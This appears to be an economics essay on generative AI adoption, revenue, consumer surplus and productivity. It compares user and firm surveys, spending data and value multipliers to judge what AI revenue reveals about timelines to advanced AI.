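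ChatGPT probably has somewhat fewer than 1.2 billion distinct users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted logins for signed-in users and browser cookies for everyone else. Under that method, someone with separate work and home accounts counts as two users. OpenAI may have changed its method since, and nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many people are counted more than once.

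More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or about 8% of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a short Chinese summary of a December Bloomberg report. In February, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, of whom over 50 million had individual subscriptions and over 9 million used it through a paying business. If the 100 million includes both groups, paying users grew by about 70% in ten months, while weekly users grew by a third.

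Most people who use AI don't use it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans were using generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day. So more than half of Americans use AI in a typical week, and about 15% use it daily.

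Use at work is lower. The best long-running source is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked working-age Americans about generative AI since August 2024. TechInformed reports that 43% of workers used AI on the job in January 2026. Poleg, who tracks the survey's results, reports that nearly four in ten had used it for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, up from about three in ten in late 2024. According to the Stanford lab, Gallup also found that use at work has recently kept growing, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a decline.

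### The PC, the internet and the smartphone

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the share had risen to 54.6% by August 2025. Quality Digest describes that rate as far higher than adoption of the personal computer or the early commercial internet at the same age.

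A technology's age depends on when we start counting. The three economists start with each technology's first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT for generative AI, released in November 2022, and the IBM PC for personal computers, released in 1981. Roughly a fifth of American adults used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, and more than twice that share used generative AI three years after ChatGPT's.

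Other starting years are easy to defend. Apple had sold a popular home computer since 1977, which would make the PC seven years old in 1984 and its spread much slower. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, which would make generative AI five years old in August 2025. Counting the PC from 1977 and AI from 2022 makes AI's spread look fast by comparison, while counting them from 1981 and 2020 makes it look slower.

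AI's lead in overall use is probably large enough to hold under any reasonable choice of starting date. At work, AI has no clear lead. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, from July 2026, describes generative AI as spreading about as fast as PCs did in the 1980s, so moving a starting date by a year or two is enough to change which technology is ahead. The comparison at work matters more for revenue, because most of AI companies' revenue comes from businesses.

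Smartphones are a closer comparison than PCs because they spread recently and to nearly everybody. About a third of American adults owned one in 2011, four years after the first iPhone, while generative AI reached 62% in three and a half years. The starting date is again debatable, since many office workers had carried a BlackBerry for years before the iPhone.

Generative AI was also much easier to adopt than the PC, the internet or the smartphone. An IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, several thousand dollars in today's money, and the early internet required a computer, a modem and a phone line. Smartphone users needed a new device and usually a monthly contract. ChatGPT required only a web browser, which most people already had on their phones, and the basic version was free. Hardware companies also had to build factories and ship products to shops before anybody could buy them.

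Trying a free chatbot is weaker evidence of its value than buying an early PC was. A family that bought a PC in 1984 must have expected it to be worth thousands of dollars, while someone who tries a free chatbot need only expect it to be worth a few minutes. The 8% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users who pay for it are therefore more comparable to early PC buyers than its users as a whole, although even paying users can cancel after a month.

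Facebook is free to use, like ChatGPT, so comparing the two removes most of the difference in price. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* counts from each product's launch day and finds that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. But ChatGPT had far more potential users from its first day. Only about 2.5 billion people were online when Facebook reached a billion users in 2012, compared with around 6 billion now. Facebook had reached about 40% of people online by then, while ChatGPT has now reached about 20%.

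### Why surveys of firms disagree

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results, and 25.0% of firms said yes in the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, measures the share of its customers that pay for an AI product each month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports that the share was 56.8% in October.

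Surveys of managers give even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, discusses another survey of executives, run by the Atlanta Fed. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) summarizes the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes an official figure once a year.

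| Survey | Period | Sample | What counts as adoption | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Using at least one of several listed AI technologies | 20% |
| Census Bureau (Kent Applied) | October 2026 | US firms with employees | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp (Kharazian) | October 2026 | Ramp's US customers | Paying for an AI product that month | 57% |
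| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed (Allen) | November 2025 | US executives, with firms weighted by number of employees | The firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| McKinsey (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

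Firm size is one reason for the spread. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau counts a three-person bakery and a national bank equally, while the Atlanta Fed gives the bank thousands of times as much weight. Large firms also use AI more. In the Census surveys up to early October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% in each size class below 50 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

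Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted probably explain most of the disagreement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper by Census Bureau researchers, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that weighting the same answers by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. The Atlanta Fed's figure for November was 78%, so weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

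The wording of a survey question affects the adoption rate it measures. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and then to about 18% when the bureau asked about "any business function" instead. The old question had missed nearly half of the use that the new one measured. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some people had answered no and then, in a follow-up interview, described using AI for hiring or accounting.

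The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The measured share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new term and rose to 25.0% in the next. Changes this small are normal between surveys, so the new term seems to have had little effect on the results, though two surveys are too few to rule out a small one.

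Surveys also differ in whether one employee's use counts. If a clerk at a building firm uses ChatGPT to write letters without the owner knowing, a survey of workers will record an AI user, but the owner will tell the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

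Even the 23% is probably too low. Weighting firms by number of employees raises it to 41%, which should mean that 41% of employees work at a firm where at least one person uses AI. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI themselves. The share who work at a firm with at least one user should be much higher, since many non-users work alongside users. Many of the people who answer for their firms seem either not to know that their colleagues use AI or not to think it counts.

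Ramp's figures avoid this problem because they rely on payments, but its customers aren't typical businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp's data also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since 36% work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

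The same problems affect comparisons between countries. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead. Eurostat's figure for 2025 is 20%, above the 17–18% that the Census Bureau found at the end of that year. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and names specific technologies, such as speech recognition, which may remind people of AI they would otherwise forget. The workers' answers are probably the better guide. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes an important part of the differences between countries to the mix of workers and firms, and finds more AI use where employers actively encourage it.

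For a forecaster, the trend within one survey is more useful than its level. The Census figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, about 0.7 percentage points a month. Ramp's rose from 46.6% in December to 56.8% in October, about one point a month. Neither trend resembles the exponential growth of AI revenue.

Firms have predicted this trend fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected 22% of businesses to be using AI within six months, and the figure reached 21–22% by July. Their spring forecasts were too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that no more than 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, but the share reached 25% by November.

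### Trials and routine use

These surveys count a firm that pays for one trial subscription the same as a firm that runs its whole claims department on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses Census Bureau data on 15 business functions to show how widely AI is used within firms. Of the firms using AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, followed by strategy and IT. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take over any of them.

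Individual workers show a similar pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and under 3% of job tasks. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the past week. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

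The best-known claim about trials is that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's NANDA project published in the summer of 2025. The researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences.

The headline was misleading. The 5% of organizations that succeeded had put a custom or specialized AI tool into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. But only about 20% had piloted such a tool, so about a quarter of those that tried one succeeded. About 50% had piloted general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 40% had put them into use. Critics also objected that the sample was small, that executives' impressions are a poor measure of returns, and that the project had an interest in the outcome because the report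 recommended AI agents and the project was developing technology for them.

The figure from early 2025 predates the coding agents that set off the revenue surge of 2026. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed some increase in operating profit to AI, according to Benaich. This result is also based on respondents' impressions, and most of them reported no such gain.

### Coding tools

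Programmers have gone furthest from occasional use to routine use. The main tools are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Their makers publish different figures, which makes the tools hard to rank:

- **Claude Code** had a run rate of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026.
- **Codex** had 1.6 million users in early March, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*. Panto, a software vendor that collects such statistics, gives 7–8 million by mid-July.
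- **GitHub Copilot** had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, which Microsoft said was 75% more than a year earlier.
- **Cursor** said in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, and Bloomberg reported $2 billion about three months later.

Codex users include people on free plans, while the Copilot figure counts only those who pay.

Estimates of how much code AI writes depend even more on the definition. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of the changes that programmers submit to public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Three years earlier, GitHub had said that Copilot was writing 46% of the code of programmers who had it switched on. The Copilot figure is larger partly because it counts only people who used the tool. Copilot also mostly completed lines that a person had begun,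 whereas Claude Code can carry out a whole change, so AI tools could improve a great deal without the percentage changing.

Office workers who aren't developers have begun to use coding agents. About a fifth of Codex users in June were knowledge workers outside software development, according to Panto, and their number was growing three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that the two products together had about 10 million weekly users on July 21 and more than 35 million by the end of September. Despite this growth, OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months that autumn, though some of the new users may start paying later.

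### Spending per customer

Ramp's data help show how much of Anthropic's growth came from new customers and how much from higher spending per customer. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic grew 2.7-fold, from 16.7% in December 2025 to 44.8% in October 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold over about the same period. If Ramp's customers are a fair guide to Anthropic's, revenue per customer grew about 3.4-fold, so higher spending contributed somewhat more than new customers did. This is consistent with the high revenue retention reported in Anthropic's prospectus.

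Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Many of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The next table compares October with July, using PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026).

| Firms, by AI spending | July 2026, per employee | October 2026, per employee | Increase |
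| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% (median) | $7,400 | $10,200 | 38% |
| Top 10% | $650 | $801 | 23% |
| Median firm | About $12 | $16.32 | About a third |

These are monthly amounts. Kharazian calls growth outside the top group sluggish, which is true in dollars. In percentage terms, the median firm's spending rose almost as fast as that of the top 1%, but it started so low that the increase was only about $4 a month per employee.

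A firm that spends $10,200 a month on AI per employee spends over $120,000 a year on each, as much as many professionals earn. Each employee may not be directing a full-time AI worker, because the bill can include customers' use. For example, a start-up with five staff might sell an AI tutor to 100,000 students, whose use would account for most of its bill.

Spending also remains concentrated by type of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service is the main exception. Its share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian warns that it may never match engineering, partly because companies can answer customers' questions with cheaper models. This supports the suspicion that AI has only one very large market so far, and that a second is just starting to develop.

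Customers can use far more AI without paying much more. In October, the average price per million tokens fell 21%, while AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures describe the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by nearly 30%, so a forecaster would see much faster growth by counting tokens than by counting dollars.

Token spending on Anthropic by Ramp's customers rose only 0.5% in October, although Anthropic's own run rate rose about 14%. Both figures could be right, because Ramp's data cover few foreign customers and may miss models bought through a cloud company. But the difference suggests that Anthropic's recovery came from a fairly narrow group of large customers. For OpenAI, the 2.1% change in Ramp's data is close to the flat run rate in press reports.

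### What adoption adds to the case for short timelines

Once AI is widely adopted, better models spread faster. A bank that already uses Claude has been through most of the delays that Amodei described at large companies, so it can switch to a better model within days. Future improvements in AI should therefore show up in revenue sooner than past ones did.

User counts are much weaker evidence of how capable AI is. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who hands over a month's programming. We would expect about a billion users even if AI were an ordinary but very popular technology, as Facebook was, so reaching that number should hardly change anyone's odds that AGI is near. User counts will also level off regardless of progress. Since 62% of Americans already use generative AI, the number of American users can grow by at most a factor of 1.6.

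Spending per employee could rise much further, and some of that growth could come without better models, from ordinary firms copying the heaviest users. The United States has about 135 million private-sector employees. If every employer spent $801 a month on each of them, as Ramp's top 10% do, AI companies would earn about $1.3 trillion a year from American businesses alone. That is more than twice the US revenue that Greenblatt took as a sign that AI makes up a fifth of the economy. Spending at that level everywhere is unlikely with current models, because some businesses, such as hotel chains, have much less use for AI than software firms do.

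Customers giving AI longer tasks with less supervision would be better evidence of capability. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looks for this by examining which days of the week Ramp's customers use AI. Agents that worked around the clock would use a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

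The test is good at detecting agents that run without anyone starting them, but it can miss long tasks, because an agent that a programmer starts on Monday morning can work alone for six hours and finish that afternoon. The fall in Sunday's share may also reflect new customers. Start-up founders who program at weekends adopted AI early, and as insurers and law firms join them, that share will drop even if nobody supervises AI more closely.

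Customer retention is also good evidence of capability, especially when customers can easily switch. If a firm could move its work to a cheaper model in an afternoon but keeps paying more for Claude or GPT, that model can probably do something the cheaper one can't. Ramp found that the most expensive models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, even as average prices fell, so customers were still willing to pay for the most capable models.

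## Whether revenue understates or overstates the value AI creates

A firm that keeps paying for an expensive model probably gets at least as much value as it pays for, but revenue doesn't measure how much more it gets. If Claude costs an insurer $100 a month and saves it $1,000 in staff time, Anthropic records only the $100 as revenue. The capture share, the fraction of the value that AI companies collect as revenue, is then a tenth. Forecasters often use the inverse, a multiplier, which in this example puts the value at ten times the revenue.

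Revenue can also exceed the value AI creates for society. A scammer who pays $100 for AI and uses it to steal $1,000 adds as much to an AI company's sales as an insurer that spends $100 on it for legitimate work.

### What AI is worth to the people who use it

Suppose Ana would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20. The $30 difference is her consumer surplus. Ben uses the free version and would pay up to $8 for it, so his surplus is $8. The company earns $20 from a service worth $58 to the two of them.

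Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so economists have to estimate the consumer surplus with surveys. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 1,500 US adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve. The median valuation is the price at which half would accept, and the average is the area under the curve up to $500. Anyone who gives up AI also stops paying for it, so the answers measure what users gain beyond what they pay.

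| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average valuation, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus, per year | $116B | $172B |

The total is the average valuation times the number of users times twelve. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

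The same group earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, which Collis calculated from 82.3 million users and the same $98 a month. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes his and Brynjolfsson's comparison of that estimate with the roughly $7 billion that four large AI companies earned in the United States in 2024. On those figures, consumers received about 93% of the benefit.

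These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In the 2026 survey, 12% of people refused even $500. If we count each of them at $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The blogger stevenc81 points out in *what ai is actually worth* that using the median would reduce the total from $172 billion to $16 billion.

But the median is the wrong statistic for estimating a total. If nine people wouldn't miss AI and a tenth would pay $100 to keep it, the group would lose $100 of value without it, even though the median is zero. The blogger is still right that the estimate is fragile. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so respondents could refuse $500 without losing any money. On the other hand, the $500 cap leaves out any value above it.

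The blogger stevenc81 also objects that nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, a benefit the blogger would count in business accounts instead. Work use raised the median valuation by about $9 a month. After these and other corrections, the blogger's estimate is roughly $25 billion a year, with a range of $5–60 billion.

Whether users pay for AI is a poor indicator of how much they benefit from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median valuation was about $37 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent users, while access to a paid subscription added only about $3.

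The survey also asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and valuations didn't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If OpenAI tried to charge the average user $124 a month, most would presumably switch to a rival. Much of the surplus therefore exists because AI companies compete, and no single company could collect it.

### How much innovators have kept

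Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% (range 1.3% to 3.3%) of the gains from innovation in US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. In his central case, an innovator keeps around 7% of the gain at first, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or improve on it. After ten years the share is below 1%, while customers continue to benefit.

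Nordhaus's 2.2% covers only profit above a normal return on investment, whereas revenue also has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Treating 2.2% as the share of AI's value captured in revenue would therefore overstate that value, putting it at about 45 times revenue. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services, spends $95 on its costs, including a normal return for investors, and keeps $5. If the $5 is 2.2% of the total gain, that gain is $227. Adding back the $95 of costs makes the service worth $322 to customers, or about three times revenue.

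The share also varies between industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, contrasts drug companies, whose patents can protect a large part of the gain, with weather forecasting, where improvements are public and nobody can keep the benefit. Nordhaus expected information businesses to keep little, because information costs a lot to produce but little to copy.

Nordhaus thought investors in the late 1990s had overlooked how little of the gains from innovation companies keep. The value of internet and computer companies rose by almost $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of those gains. At the historical share of 7%, he calculated, the increase should have been about $410 billion.

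### Value that never becomes revenue

Price cuts can raise the value AI creates while lowering revenue. Suppose a firm pays an AI company $1 per contract to check 100 contracts, and each check is worth $3 to the firm. When the price falls to 50 cents, the firm also checks 60 minor contracts, and each of those checks is worth 75 cents to it. The AI company's revenue falls from $100 to $80, while the value to the firm rises from $300 to $345.

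Consumer prices have fallen too. Google cut its entry-level AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Each existing subscriber saved $3 a month, and Google received over a third less revenue for the same service.

Businesses can save much more by sending only their hardest questions to the best models. *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026), a Chinese article about subscription costs, mentions research cited by the Wall Street Journal in which some companies cut their AI costs by up to 95% this way. If the work is just as good, a company that cuts its costs by 95% gets the same value from AI while generating a twentieth of the revenue for AI providers.

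AI that firms run for themselves may bring in no AI revenue. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers pays for chips and electricity but pays no developer. Google makes no sale when it uses Gemini to improve its search results, and Anthropic makes none when its engineers write code with Claude. Anthropic's internal use is especially relevant to timelines, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI closer long before it leads to a product customers can buy.

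### Revenue that adds little or no value

SemiAnalysis bought subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding and agent tasks until it reached the weekly limits. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT plan could supply up to $14,000 of tokens at OpenAI's developer prices. 科技刀哥 puts the figure for Anthropic's $200 plan at about $8,000.

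These are list prices, so they overstate the companies' costs. According to the article, OpenAI starts to lose money on its plan when a customer uses about 5.7% of the allowance, and Anthropic when a customer uses about 10%. Both figures imply that serving tokens costs roughly a quarter of the list price. A customer who used the full allowance would therefore cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month and Anthropic about $2,000.

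Customers can benefit from AI services sold below cost. A programmer who pays $200 for help worth $500 is better off. But if the help takes $2,000 of computing, the economy has spent $1,500 more than the help is worth, and the programmer would cancel at any price that covered the cost. That revenue is a poor basis for a forecast because it would disappear if investors stopped paying the difference.

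Subsidized plans can't account for most of Anthropic's sales, since subscriptions of all kinds make up 21% of its revenue. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) call the plans "highly subsidized" in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* but think they can make sense as marketing. According to Rijo, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including research, fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Its operating loss in the third quarter doesn't show that it sells below cost either, because the loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations.

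It is less clear whether OpenAI covers the cost of serving its customers. OpenAI made an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), but that loss includes research spending. OpenAI has since halved the usage included in its $200 plan, which should reduce the subsidy.

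Revenue from trials may not last either. A firm that pays $100,000 for a six-month trial and then cancels has gained little beyond learning that the tool didn't suit it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which nearly 1,000 companies had invested in AI but "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

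Fast growth can hide much trial spending. If revenue triples in a year entirely because new customers join, those who joined in the last six months account for 42% of it, and many of them may still be deciding whether to stay. The share is probably smaller at Anthropic, because most of its growth comes from customers who had already been with it for a year. Its run rate also rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in October, so any cuts by disappointed customers were too small to stop overall growth.

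Some firms buy AI only to keep up with competitors. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case might each spend $100,000 on AI to write longer and better arguments. The purchase is rational because each firm would be more likely to lose without it. But if both improve equally, the same side wins as would have without AI, and the clients pay more. Job applicants who use AI to send hundreds of applications are in a similar contest with employers who buy AI to sort through them. This kind of spending is hard to measure because the same tool may also save each firm time.

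AI can also take sales from other products without adding much. If a magazine buys a $20 AI illustration instead of a $20 stock photograph that would have done just as well, AI revenue rises by $20 and the magazine is no better off. If the AI illustration replaces one that would have cost $200, the magazine saves $180. The illustrator loses $200, but the economy gains if the illustrator finds other work. So displacement can create a lot of value, depending on what people do with the time and money it frees.

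Prohibited uses are a small part of revenue. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Anthropic attributes 5–7% of that, or $1.7–2.3 billion, to customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Some of these customers may have broken a commercial rule without harming anyone, while some harmful customers probably went undetected. If Anthropic lost the full 7% but its revenue tripled every year, it would make up the loss in less than four weeks.

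### How a $100 purchase enters GDP

GDP counts the value of final goods and services. When a business buys AI as an input to something it sells, statisticians subtract the cost of the AI from the value of those sales to avoid counting it twice.

Suppose a law firm sells $1,000 of contract work to households. It then starts buying $100 of AI. For simplicity, neither the law firm nor the AI company buys anything else.

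| Case | Law firm's sales | Law firm's contribution | AI company's contribution | Total in GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| AI makes no difference | $1,000 | $900 | $100 | $1,000 |
| The firm does 30% more work | $1,300 | $1,200 | $100 | $1,300 |
| The firm cuts its prices by 20% for the same work | $800 | $700 | $100 | $800 |

AI revenue is $100 in all three cases with AI, while GDP stays the same, rises by $300 or falls by $200. In the case with lower prices, households get the same work and have $200 left to spend on something else. Statisticians adjust real GDP for price changes, so it doesn't fall, and it can rise if the firm needs fewer staff and the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

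A household's $20 subscription counts toward GDP as final spending. Free use adds nothing directly, so GDP excludes nearly all of the $183 billion in consumer surplus.

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and its effect on GDP depends on what those businesses do with the AI. We therefore can't add AI revenue to GDP, and even if AI companies' sales equaled a fifth of GDP, AI wouldn't necessarily make up a fifth of the economy.

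### What supports the multipliers

Greenblatt offered his multiplier of ten tentatively and did not base it on a measurement. He noted that the true figure could be lower because AI displaces other sales, and he also considered three and five. The multiplier of six in the debate over Schubert's essay came from an AI's answer to a commenter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, when surveys put the consumer surplus in the United States alone at $116 billion. Consumers therefore received value worth at least nine times what they paid. This ratio is close to Greenblatt's multiplier of ten but doesn't support it, because the multiplier is about GDP, which excludes consumer surplus, and has to apply mainly to businesses.

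For businesses, we can calculate how much more productive AI would have to make each worker. If an employer spends $6,000 a year on AI for a programmer who costs $150,000, a multiplier of three would require AI to add $18,000 of value, or 12% of the programmer's cost. A multiplier of six would require 24%, and ten would require 40%. All three are possible, and the higher ones would be more plausible if the programmer relied on coding agents all day.

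A large multiplier is harder to justify for the heaviest spenders. In Ramp's data, the median firm among the top 1% spends $10,200 a month per employee, or about $122,000 a year. A multiplier of ten would require AI to add over $1.2 million a year per employee, and even a multiplier of three would require about $370,000. Some of these firms resell AI to their own customers, so the per-employee figures exaggerate the problem. But the top 1% account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so the average multiplier depends mostly on them.

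The typical firm in Ramp's data spends only about $16 a month per employee on AI. If AI saved each employee a few hours a month, it would create ten times its price in value. Firms usually give AI their most valuable tasks first, so this multiplier should fall as a firm spends more. Since Anthropic grew mainly because existing customers spent more, a multiplier of three seems a safer assumption than ten for its current revenue, though the evidence for either is thin.

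A lower multiplier raises the revenue that AI companies need before AI has a given effect on GDP. For Greenblatt's $6 trillion effect, they need $600 billion in revenue with a multiplier of ten and $2 trillion with a multiplier of three. The lower multiplier delays the effect by the time revenue takes to grow about 3.3-fold, which is the ratio between the two multipliers.

| Yearly growth factor | From ten to six | From ten to five | From ten to three |
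| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 8 months | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 9 months | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |

If revenue keeps tripling every year, the choice between a factor of three and a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year, less than many other disagreements about timelines do. The choice becomes important if growth slows.

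### Whether the capture share will rise or fall

AI companies' share of the value of any particular task will probably fall over time. Once several companies offer a model that can do the task, competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. Novaknown cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose an AI can do a job that costs an employer $100,000 a year in wages, using $30,000 of computing. Competing suppliers would charge a little over $30,000, so the value would be about three times the revenue. If better chips and software reduced the computing cost to $10,000, the price would fall too, and the value would be nearly ten times the revenue. AI companies would then collect a third as much for the same job.

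New abilities, by contrast, let developers capture more of the value they create, because a company can charge close to what a job is worth while only its model can do it. Developers can also collect more by selling finished products, such as a contract-review service, instead of tokens. A shortage of chips would keep prices high too, but chipmakers and cloud companies would receive much of the money.

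AI companies may have recently captured a larger share of the value consumers get from AI. ChatGPT's paying users seem to have grown about twice as fast as its total users during 2026, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average American user valued AI slightly less in July than in March. These figures cover different populations and exclude businesses, so they are weak evidence about the overall share.

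The overall share still seems more likely to fall as AI improves, unless one company gets so far ahead that rivals can't match its models within a few months. If it does fall, revenue will grow more slowly than value. If AI's value grew tenfold while the multiplier rose from three to ten, revenue would only triple, and a forecaster waiting for revenue to reach a fixed threshold would recognize the change too late.

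## The gap between adoption and measured productivity

If AI is worth several times what customers pay for it, it should eventually raise productivity, or output per hour of work. Economists have found large gains on some tasks, much smaller gains at most firms, and very little in the national figures that they can confidently attribute to AI.

### Programming tasks

METR (2026) has run two randomized trials of AI with experienced programmers. The first took place in early 2025 with 16 software engineers, who expected AI to make them faster, according to Fortune. They listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

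That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the coding agents that set off the revenue surge. METR started its second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

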